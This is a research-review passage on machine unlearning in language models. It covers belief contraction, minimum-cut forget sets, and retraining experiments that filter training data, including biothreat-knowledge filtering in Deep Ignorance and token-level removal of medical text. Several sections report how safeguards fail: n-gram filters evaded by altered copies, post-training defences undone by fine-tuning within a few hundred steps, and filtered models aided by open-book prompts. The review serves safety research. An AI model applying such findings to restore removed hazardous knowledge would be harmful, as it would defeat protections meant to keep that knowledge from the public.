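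In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make that choice. For each target, they search the model for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. They question the model about related facts, and they find chains that its answers don't reveal by decoding names from its intermediate layers. Another language model then checks whether each chain supports the target.

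Their method, DUMIC, gives each fact in these chains a weight equal to the model's confidence in it. It then finds a minimum cut, which is a set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. Fast algorithms exist for this problem, so restricting derivations to chains avoids the general problem, which is NP-hard.

Wang and colleagues tested 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels on two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. On Qwen, the cut added 136 supporting facts to the 100 targets, while forgetting every supporting fact they found would have added 516. Forgetting is measured by how far the model's confidence in the supporting chains fell, and a score of 1 means every chain was broken. Locality is the share of answers about nearby, unrelated facts that stayed the same. Each cell below gives forgetting, then locality.

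| Model and method | Targets only | Cheapest cut | All supporting facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain data | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 0.690 / 0.905 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain data | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.583 / 0.844 | 0.999 / 0.196 |

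Training on the cut breaks more chains than training on the targets alone, and it usually does less damage than removing everything. On Gemma, gradient ascent even had better locality with the cut than with the targets alone, possibly because the cut version trained for one pass through the data instead of two.

Part of the improvement comes from training on more examples. To control for this, Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only forget set on Qwen to the same size, 236 examples. With gradient ascent, this raised the forgetting score from 0.799 to 0.871, compared with 0.926 for the cut, so the extra examples account for more than half of the original gain. Across the five methods tested, the cut still scored 0.033 to 0.167 higher on forgetting, but its locality was always lower. With gradient ascent, locality was 0.745 for the cut and 0.857 for the enlarged set.

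The cut also can't break chains that the search didn't find. On Gemma, the search ended with 1,376 supporting chains, while a reference graph built from the novels had 2,794. Wang and colleagues think missed chains may partly explain why the average forgetting score on Qwen fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.729 with 200.

### Is the cheapest cut the right one?

When one cut has a lower total weight than every other, the rule gives a single forget set and so a single retrained reference. But with five independent pairs and equal weights, all 32 choices tie.

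Using confidence as the weight also makes the answer depend on the particular model. Suppose the model assigns 95% confidence to Camila's husband being Xavier and 90% to Wyatt's father being Xavier. The minimum-weight cut removes the fact about Wyatt's father. Another training run on the same data might reverse the two figures, and the cut would then remove the fact about Camila's husband. In the usual definition of unlearning, the forget set doesn't depend on the original model's random seed.

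Other ways to weight the facts would be just as reasonable. An operator could count how many other conclusions depend on each fact, or consider whom the fact concerns. If Camila asked the model to forget that Wyatt is her child, she might rather it forget her marriage than a fact about Xavier and his son, but her request doesn't specify which. Choosing the minimum cut is therefore a convention for selecting among acceptable sets. It is sensible if the aim is to limit damage, which is what Wang and colleagues use it for.

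### Giving up a belief

Philosophers and logicians studied the same choice long before anyone tried to make language models forget. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what is now the standard theory of rational belief change, known as AGM after their initials. One of its operations is contraction, in which someone gives up a belief $p$ without necessarily coming to believe the opposite. The remaining beliefs must not imply $p$, and the person should lose as little else as possible.

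The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the theory starts from remainders, the largest subsets of the old beliefs that don't imply $p$. For a plain list of facts, with Wu and colleagues' rules as the logic, a remainder is exactly what is left after removing one minimal deep unlearning set. The family has two remainders, and five independent pairs give 32.

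In AGM, a selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps the beliefs that all of these share. The theory also sets six conditions for a rational contraction, and its main theorem shows that the operations meeting all six are exactly those that some selection function produces. Different selection functions can give different results, so the conditions don't determine which beliefs to give up.

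Full meet contraction avoids the choice by keeping only what all the remainders have in common. For Camila's family, this removes both premises. For five independent pairs, it removes all ten premises, though removing five would be enough. Full meet contraction therefore gives deep unlearning a unique reference, but one that omits far more than necessary. The encyclopedia describes the method as having "highly unrealistic properties." Wang and colleagues tested something close to it when they included all supporting facts in the forget set, and gradient ascent on that set reduced locality to zero on Gemma.

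Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, which he called epistemic entrenchment, and giving up the least entrenched first. A person would generally give up a single observation before a law of nature. The ranking determines the result, much as confidence determines the minimum cut, but the person whose beliefs are changing has to supply it.

The basic theory assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Later versions start from a belief base, a list of beliefs held independently, and treat the rest as derived. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob derives the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her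 party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

Retraining is more like changing a belief base, because the operator deletes documents and whatever the model derived from them loses its support. Suppose one training set states both premises about Camila's family and also that Wyatt is her child, while another states only the premises. The same facts follow from both. But if the operator deletes the fact about Camila's husband, the first training set still states that Wyatt is her child, while the second no longer implies it. So what we need to delete depends on which facts the data states explicitly, as well as on which facts follow from others.

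### Changing a model's mind

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to language models in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They argue that model editing, which aims to change particular facts a model has learned, inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision. If a model must learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. Denying a true fact often raises the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several plausible addresses and little reason to prefer one.

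Forgetting is less demanding than this, since a model that forgets where the prime minister lives doesn't need to learn another address. The difficulty is deciding which supporting facts to remove.

Hase and colleagues also show how to get a unique answer under controlled conditions. They trained a small language model on sentences about an artificial world where, for example, a person's place of study affects their likely occupation. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences and used it to calculate exactly how probable each fact should be after an edit. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the edited language model answered correctly only 1% of the time.

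This standard works because the researchers specify the evidence. Their Bayesian model counts sentences, so we could forget any chosen set of sentences exactly by subtracting them from the counts, as Cao and Yang did with naive Bayes. But to forget that someone is an architect, we would still have to decide whether to delete only the sentences about their job or also those about where they studied.

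### Where the formal results stop

A language model doesn't infer everything that follows from the facts it has learned. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation often didn't add up to one, even before any edit. A model that has learned who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are may never combine the two facts. Wu and colleagues' definition still makes sense in that case if we worry that a person could extract both facts and draw the conclusion, but it is stricter than necessary if we only care about what the model itself will output.

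The danger extends beyond invented families. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning algorithms on three language models and found that forgotten facts could leak through other lines of reasoning. Questions that required several steps sometimes recovered them more easily than direct ones.

Explicit rules are also hard to write, even for family relationships. One of the EDU-RELAT rules, as printed, makes a man the child of his wife's parents. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, point out that many real inferences are uncertain. Unlearning might remove the fact that a certain person is a company's chief executive but leave the facts that this person attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. Each remaining fact makes it more likely that this person is the chief executive, but neither proves it.

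Wei and colleagues therefore replace fixed rules with a judge, a person or a strong language model, who scores how well the remaining facts support the target. A fact counts as forgotten if it scores at or below a threshold $\gamma$. This covers more kinds of inference, but the minimal sets now depend on the judge and the threshold. A better reasoner might recover the fact from clues that a weaker one missed.

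Documents also rarely state only one fact. A wedding announcement might name Camila, Xavier, their parents and the town where they met. Deleting the announcement to remove the marriage would also remove the other facts, and other documents might still mention the marriage. The smallest set of facts to remove therefore needn't correspond to the smallest set of documents to remove.

Many concepts can't easily be broken down into facts and rules. We can write "Wyatt's father is Xavier" as a triple, but there is no comparable list of premises from which a model derives how to draw Spiderman. We therefore can't count the minimal sets for Spiderman as we did for Camila's family, and only experiments can show which deletions leave a model unable to draw him.

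## Retraining experiments: what models can do after the material is removed

Several research groups have removed material from a language model's training data, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and tested what the new model could still do. This is affordable for models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Some groups removed particular passages of text, while others tried to remove a whole subject, such as medicine.

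In both cases the researchers needed a rule that a computer could apply to billions of words. They selected text by its content because it isn't practical to work out how each passage would affect the model. The experiments then measure the effect on the model, so they test how well removing text by content produces the intended ignorance.

### Deleting passages that a model can recite

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, asked whether a model could still recite a passage after retraining without it. They proceeded in four steps:

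1. They trained a language model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25 and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. They collected every passage that passed.
3. They deleted these passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test on the deleted passages.

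They did this with models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model could recite 76,648 passages and the largest 175,813. Most of the results came from the model with 1.6 billion parameters, which could recite 151,598.

The third step depends on what counts as the same passage. Liu and colleagues used n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Their filter moves a window of 50 tokens through the training data and deletes the window if it shares any n-gram with a recited passage. If $n$ is 50, the filter deletes only exact copies. If $n$ is 5, five matching tokens in a row are enough for the filter to delete the window.

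After exact filtering, the retrained models could still reproduce up to 40% of the deleted passages. When $n$ was 5, the share fell to about 1%, or about 1,500 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Model size made little difference to these shares.

The stricter filters deleted far more text. The last column in the table below is the reported share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Shortest match that triggers deletion | Share of training tokens deleted | Tokens deleted |
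|---|---:|---:|
| 50 tokens | 0.05% | 17 million |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 210 million |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 540 million |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 10.4 billion |

The 151,598 passages contain fewer than 8 million tokens if each is counted once, so the strictest filter deleted more than a thousand times as much text as they contain. The passages include up to seven million different five-token sequences, many of which must be ordinary phrases that occur all over the web. The size of the deletion may also explain part of the drop to 1%, since the new model had much less distinct text to learn from.

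As with the thresholds for Spiderman, each row of the table gives a different retrained reference, and the passages alone aren't enough to choose between them.

### Why deleted passages come back

One of the passages that survived exact filtering comes from a genealogy website. Given a prompt introducing the family history of the surname Mienert-barth, the retrained model continues with the site's invitation to join its community by "adding to to our knowldge" of the name, reproducing both the doubled word and the misspelling. Another surviving passage, about the surname Newland, has much the same wording. The site evidently uses a template, so deleting the passage about one family leaves the template on other families' pages. The model only has to copy the surname from the prompt.

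A second surviving passage defines dyslexia as a learning disability that is neurological in origin. Many websites quote definitions like this, with small differences in punctuation or in the surrounding words, and an exact filter misses these near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues picked a few surviving passages at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. They counted a text as similar if fewer than 20 insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the passage.

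Some near-duplicates share only short runs of tokens with the original, so they also get past a filter that looks for runs of 20 or 10. As $n$ shrinks, fewer of these near-duplicates remain, and a growing share of the surviving passages are patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the surviving passages to GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data. It could complete a larger share of the passages that survived strict filters than of those that survived only the exact filter. They found no case in which a model had composed a passage creatively, without similar text or an obvious pattern to work from.

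If a retrained model can still recite a removed passage because near-duplicates stayed in the training data, the forget set was too narrow, and a broader set would give a reference that can't recite it. But if the passage is a count in Roman numerals, no sensible deletion would prevent the model from completing it. A requester could hardly object, because anyone who knows Roman numerals could do the same.

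The 40% figure may not apply to text in general, because Liu and colleagues tested only passages that the first model could already recite. Models tend to memorize text that recurs, so the sample contains an unusually large number of passages with near-duplicates. Taking the opening of each document probably also favored headings and standard introductions. The result is good evidence that exact deletion fails for recurring text, but it doesn't show how often a fact about a private person would survive the deletion of the few pages that mention it.

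### Altered copies that no filter matches

Liu and colleagues tested whether a better value of $n$ would help by adding text to a model's training instead of removing it. They chose texts that existing models could not have seen, made altered copies that an n-gram filter would miss, and fine-tuned models on the copies alone. The main targets were excerpts of about 1,000 characters each from a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post about tokenization by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and a Google announcement of a quantum chip.

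They altered the texts in several ways:

- They cut the text into overlapping chunks and surrounded each chunk with random tokens.
- They replaced tokens at various positions with random ones. If at least one token in every $n$ changes, no run of $n$ tokens survives in any copy.
- They switched letters at random between upper and lower case. A person can still read the result, but the model receives a very different sequence of tokens.

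The experiments trained models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters on up to 2,000 altered copies of each text. Models mostly failed to learn a text from chunks only 25 tokens long. Replacing tokens with random ones worked much better. Even the smallest model could reproduce a target exactly after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random, because different copies preserved different tokens. Changing the case of letters also generally worked, and larger models usually did better.

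So for any reasonable $n$, someone can build a training set that passes the filter but still lets a model learn the text. These copies are artificial, and Liu and colleagues did not get the same effect from ordinary web text. But the experiment shows that an n-gram filter can classify a text as absent when nearly all of its information is still in the training set.

Liu and colleagues don't think a better measure of similarity would fix this. Nobody could have made the altered copies without the original, and a definition based only on the finished dataset ignores that history. Cao and Yang's idea of lineage would include the copies because they derive from the original. A forget set defined by lineage would be well defined even when no filter could find it. But hardly anyone records which text on the web came from which, so developers can't reconstruct the set for web pages.

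Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment on verbatim completion as one of ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, of which the ten experiments changed 1.8%. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although it had never seen them in that form. This confirms that a model can recite text that its training data doesn't literally contain, but the figure isn't a second estimate of Liu and colleagues' 40%, because the models and training data were different. Running ten experiments together could have distorted the result, but they tested for interactions between the experiments and found that any effects were negligible.

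### Removing a subject

A rule for removing a subject is harder to write than one for removing a passage, because texts on the same subject needn't share any wording. Training data can instead be selected by its legal status, which avoids the question of content. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained on images with Creative Commons licenses, which let other people reuse a work. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, probably because photographers can license their own pictures of toys, costumes and theme parks even when someone else owns the characters. A rule about licenses clearly defines a retrained model, but someone who wanted a model without Disney characters would have to delete images by what they depict.

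In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text by subject to try to keep out knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. A $476,000 computing contract covered all their pretraining. As a safe stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, they studied the topics in WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover topics such as engineered viruses and the history of bioterrorism, but none of the answers is itself hazardous.

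The filter's boundary came from the benchmark's creators, who had supplied 24,453 scientific papers on the topics to be forgotten and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in the first group. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the two groups were in those papers. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

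The simpler version of the filter deletes every document that contains two or more of these terms. The blocklist includes "filoviruses", the family to which Ebola belongs, but also "memory B cells", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) and "bioinformatics". A harmless article about blood could easily contain two of these terms. When O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on documents that included ordinary web pages, it flagged 98% of those labeled as being on the target topics, but 56% of the documents it flagged lacked that label.

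In the two-stage version, O'Brien and colleagues sent flagged documents to a second, smaller language model trained to recognize the target topics. This model gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter deletes those that score above a threshold. They chose a threshold of 0.0105, which deleted about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training, which used a larger proportion of scientific text.

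These choices greatly affected how much text the filters removed. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, roughly 35 million of 410 million. The two-stage filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94%, even though both filters start from the same papers and the same idea of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. They did not try to solve that problem and used performance on the existing benchmark as their target.

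### What the filtered models knew

Models can guess the answers to many of the benchmark's questions from the options. Always choosing the longest option is right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 multiple-choice questions. They also made a second test that scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. This test calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

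The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tests for models trained with different filters. The "blocklist" filter deleted every flagged document, while the "two-stage" filter used the classifier for the final decision, with a threshold of 0.0105. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Main phase | Final phase | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, no options shown | General tests |
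|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Every filtered model scored about as well as random guessing when it wasn't shown the options, and none did much worse on the general tests. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a rule for what to remove, deleted the training material it selected and got models that lacked much of the subject but little else that the researchers measured. This is strong evidence against the claim that no retrained model could serve as a reference for forgetting a subject.

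The filtered models still scored 9 to 12 percentage points above chance on the multiple-choice test. Some of that margin may come from skill at eliminating bad options. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, scores often went up, although the texts were supposed to contain no correct information on the subject. The researchers suspect that the texts helped the models exploit features of the questions.

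The unfiltered model was also weak, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the full benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used model of similar size with far more training, scores 64.6% on the multiple-choice test and 46.3% on the other. A filter that reduces a weak model to guessing may leave a stronger one scoring higher, since the stronger model can learn more from the documents the filter misses.

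### Training the knowledge back in, or supplying it

A model might score low because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't answer correctly. Further training can help distinguish the two. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on unrelated Wikipedia text. Some of these models had learned the biology and then gone through "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. Their scores quickly recovered. The filtered models' scores did not improve.

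O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout, while the safeguards that earlier researchers had added after training generally failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms. They expect collecting suitable text to be the harder task for an attacker, since the benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

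The filtered models did well, however, when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then put the relevant abstract in front of each question. The filtered models had not learned the facts during training, but they could read a scientific abstract and use the information in it. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at these open-book questions, though no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and an open-book test together.

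If the aim was a model that doesn't know certain facts, the filter still succeeded, and a person who already has the abstract gains little from asking the model. But the filter failed if the aim was a model that can't help with a dangerous project, because the model could search the web and apply what it finds. Removing general scientific reading skills along with the facts would require a far larger forget set, including a lot of text unrelated to weapons.

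Filtering also seems to work less well for dispositions than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. The model was only slightly better than an unfiltered one at resisting fine-tuning toward harmful behavior, and it was more likely to misbehave when a prompt included a few bad examples. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while insulting someone or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. If that is right, a retrained reference will be more useful for forgetting virology than for forgetting rudeness. Their evidence is limited to small models.

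### Deleting words instead of documents

Documents mix subjects. An article on a hydroponic farm, for instance, might mention that the growing method reduces the risk of salmonella. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that medical remark or delete the entire article, including the material on farming.

A model can learn from even short passages in its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its training documents were in English, with only a few short French quotations. They therefore built a filter that removes individual tokens. They wanted a model that lacked medical knowledge but still knew related subjects, such as biology. Medicine, like the weapons benchmark, was a convenient stand-in for something more dangerous.

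Rathi and Radford first needed examples of medical and non-medical tokens. They got these using Gemma 2 9B, an existing language model whose internal activity other researchers had decomposed into thousands of features. They had another model describe the features and picked out 600 that concerned medicine. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and also labeled neighboring tokens as medical if they activated at least one. All of "insert the catheter" could therefore count as medical, even though "insert" has no medical meaning by itself. They then trained a smaller classifier that needed less compute on these labels and applied it to the training data.

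The filter can treat a medical token in two ways. Under "loss masking", the new model still reads the token as part of the surrounding text but isn't trained to predict it. Under "removal", a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it. Neither procedure quite fits the formula $A(D \setminus S)$, because the edited farm article is a new example. Retraining on it still produces a well-defined model, but "without the medical material" now has at least two meanings, which lead to different models.

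Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. To measure how much medical knowledge the filtering had removed, they worked out how much training computation an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical articles as well as each filtered model did. For the largest models, removing tokens had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of more than 7,000, while removing whole documents was like cutting it by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

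Prediction is a slightly unfair test because the filter directly keeps the model from being trained to predict medical words. But the largest filtered models also scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. The token-filtered models often answered common health questions with nonsense, including the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general subjects, though slightly worse in biology.

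The filtered models still learned to distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford could tell from a filtered model's internal activity whether a token was medical almost as reliably as they could with an unfiltered model. They had more trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They think the model separates the kinds of words it was trained to predict from those it wasn't, but learns little about the differences among the latter. This distinction was enough for later training to teach the token-removal model to decline medical questions, which it did about twice as often as the unfiltered model.

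### A model that has never seen a painting

*Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an experiment with visual style rather than medical facts. The researchers trained an image generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, only on photographs and kept out all content related to paintings. They then used a small sample of one artist's work to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the model. With the adapter, the model could produce new images in the artist's style.

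The photographs-only model is a retrained reference for forgetting painting in general, because it isn't trained on any paintings until someone supplies them. It is an unusually clear reference, since most people can tell a painting from a photograph, but the boundary still needs some care because a photograph of a street may include a mural.

But the experiment also suggests that little of a painting style is specific to paintings. The researchers traced the adapted model's output back to its training data and found that both the artworks and the photographs contributed. Presumably the photographs had already taught the model about shapes, light, color and composition, and a few paintings were enough to show how the artist treats them. Without the adapter, the model would satisfy an artist who objects only to training on her work, but not one who wants nobody to generate pictures in her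 style, because any user with a handful of her pictures could make an adapter.

The biology filter gave much longer-lasting protection against further training. One plausible reason is that the model had more information to relearn. A model can learn a style from a few pictures, but it has to learn thousands of facts about viruses separately because they don't follow from one another. A related difficulty arises when the remaining data contain enough clues for a model to work out a missing fact, which experiments on out-of-context reasoning test directly.

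### How much the choice of filter matters

On the weapons benchmark, models retrained with different filters score nearly the same. The four filtered models average between 29.9% and 31.0% across the two biology scores, while the unfiltered model averages 39.7%. With 868 questions, the standard error of a single multiple-choice score is about 1.6 percentage points, so most of the differences between filters could be noise. An evaluator checking whether an unlearning method had lowered a model's score to that of a filtered model would reach almost the same conclusion using any of the four.

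This agreement is limited evidence because the four filters share a blocklist and differ only in whether a classifier can keep some of the flagged documents. A more demanding comparison would include the filter with a threshold of 0.5, which deleted only about a ninth as much of the main dataset as the blocklist did. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with that filter but left it out of their comparison of settings.

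The choice of filter matters much more in the medical experiments. The document-filtered model predicts medical articles as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. For the token-filtered model, the figure is less than a seven-thousandth. An unlearning method that reached a hundredth would therefore pass the first reference but fall far short of the second, though both come from the same attempt to remove medicine. The document classifier scored slightly higher than the token classifier on a standard measure of accuracy, although the two were scored against different labels. The gap is therefore probably due more to whether documents or tokens were deleted than to the quality of the classifiers.

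The choice of test also matters. Both kinds of filtering brought models' scores on the medical entrance exams close to chance, so an evaluator who used only those questions could take either model as the reference and miss how differently they predict medical text.

Rathi and Radford also varied the threshold, so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Removing more made the models worse at predicting medical text and, to a lesser degree, all other text. No threshold stood out as the point where medicine was gone and only other subjects remained. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it removed more non-medical text and used more computation.

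One of their comparisons gives more hope of defining a single reference. They trained some token classifiers on labels for individual tokens and others on coarser labels that a language model had assigned to whole sentences or documents. Filtering with either kind removed medical knowledge almost equally well, although the classifiers trained on coarser labels fell further behind as the models grew. So two procedures for finding medical text can lead to similar models when both use roughly the same definition of medicine.

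However, a requester who counts nutrition and veterinary science as medicine may not share the developer's idea of the subject. None of these experiments had separate groups set their own boundaries for a subject and retrain a model for each set. That would test more directly whether "a model without medicine" describes one kind of model or several.

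## Fine-tuning experiments: inferring what was left out

A model can give an answer that none of its training documents states. It may have combined evidence from many documents during training, so its parameters already contain the conclusion before anyone asks. It may have learned only the premises and combined them when asked. Or the user may have supplied the missing information in the prompt.

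These possibilities affect the retrained reference differently. If training combines the evidence, a model retrained without any statement of a fact may still contain the fact. If the model learned only the premises, whether it appears to contain the fact depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. If the user supplied the missing information, the retrained model may lack the fact, as the requester wanted.

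Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" to describe a language model reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning, when the steps appear in neither the prompt nor the model's written answer. The term covers both combining evidence during training and silently combining premises when answering a question.

### Finding Paris from a list of distances

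In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints that remained after censorship. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents about five places with code names such as "City 50337". Each document gave a distance or compass direction, usually between a coded place and a known city. One put City 50337 about 11,800 kilometers from Santiago, and another north of Kinshasa. No document identified the five places as Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

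The researchers then asked the model which city each code stood for, without letting it write out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked for a common food in a coded city, with four dishes from nearby countries as alternatives, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

Several precautions made shortcuts unlikely. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the coded place, so the model couldn't learn the location from a close neighbor. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometers to each distance so that it wouldn't match a figure the model had memorized. They repeated the training ten times with new codes. Because a model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city, they also measured how often it gave each answer regardless of the code in the question. The fine-tuned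 models consistently beat this baseline.

They also tested a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't trained on the documents. With up to 200 of them in its prompt, it did no better than the baseline at identifying the cities. The fine-tuned model therefore probably identified the cities during training, rather than recalling the documents and working out the answer when asked.

### Which distances belong in the forget set?

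Paris is about 344 kilometers from London, 878 from Berlin and 1,053 from Madrid. Suppose three documents each give one of these distances for City 50337. The London distance places the city on a circle around London. The circle around Berlin crosses it at two points, and the Madrid distance shows which one is the city. The experiment would have excluded London, Berlin and Madrid as too close, but the geometry is the same.

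Now someone asks for the model to forget that City 50337 is Paris. None of the three documents states this, so if we select by content, the forget set is empty and the reference is the original model. If we select by effect, deleting any one document seems to be enough, because two distances always leave a second candidate:

| Distances that remain | Second place that fits |
|---|---|
| London and Berlin | The North Sea, off Yorkshire |
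| London and Madrid | The English Channel, south of Plymouth |
| Berlin and Madrid | The Alps, near Mont Blanc |

But a model that has learned some geography can rule out all of these places, since none is a city. Any two distances then identify Paris, so the operator has to delete two documents instead of one. There are still three smallest forget sets, but they are different ones. So how much the operator needs to delete about City 50337 depends on what the model learned from documents that don't mention the city.

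More generally, if any $k$ of $n$ distances identify the city, the operator has to delete $n-k+1$ of them and can choose which in

$$\binom{n}{k-1}$$

ways. The real training set compared each coded place with 500 known cities. If exact distances to any three were enough, the operator would have to delete the distances to 498 of them, and could do so in 124,750 ways.

Having so many possible retrained models is fairly harmless here, because an evaluator could use any of them. All 124,750 would lack the city's identity, and they would differ mainly in which two distances they had learned. The operator could also delete every document that mentions City 50337, which would remove only slightly more. With Camila's family, however, the operator had to choose between facts that somebody might care about.

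The choice also matters when the hints are useful in themselves. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of a model that might infer a dangerous fact about pathogens from descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Deleting those protocols would remove a lot of ordinary biology, whereas deleting every mention of an arbitrary code would remove little useful text.

### Coins, functions and hidden variables

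The other four tasks used different kinds of hidden information. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on all of them and GPT-4 on all but the functions task. They also tested Meta's Llama 3 on parity.

| Task | What each training document contains | What no document states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Models trained on a 70% and an 80% coin gave measurably different answers |
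| Functions | A function with a random name, usually with one input and its output | What the function does | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Above the baseline but poor |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | The value of each variable | GPT-3.5 gave the right value 80% probability on average |

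The coin experiments show how widely a fact can be spread across the training data. Even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability. The researchers asked their models to choose between the two figures. All the models leaned toward 80%, but those trained on an 80% coin leaned further. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

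Each coin had 1,500 training documents, so for an 80% coin about 1,200 show heads and 300 show tails. Suppose an operator wants a model to forget that the coin is biased. Deleting all 1,500 documents would leave the model ignorant about the coin. Deleting 900 of the heads would also remove the evidence of bias, but the remaining 600 flips would be evenly split, so the retrained model would learn that the coin is fair, which is false. A rule that prefers the smaller deletion would choose this second option.

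In the mixture task, the documents show numerical inputs and outputs without naming the functions or hinting that there are two, so there isn't even a name to search for. Models still did better than the baseline at picking out the two functions from a list of five. An operator who wanted to remove one function would first have to work out what it was, and could then sort the documents by checking which ones fit it.

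### Where the inference fails

The inference was unreliable even on these simple tasks. GPT-3.5 gave the correct definition of $x - 1$ about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define $x + 5$, often answering $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It was only slightly better than the baseline at combining two functions it had learned separately, although the researchers had given it practice with other functions.

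Prior knowledge sometimes overrode the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the main experiment used only famous places. If the same holds for people, hints about a private individual may lead a model to infer somebody better known.

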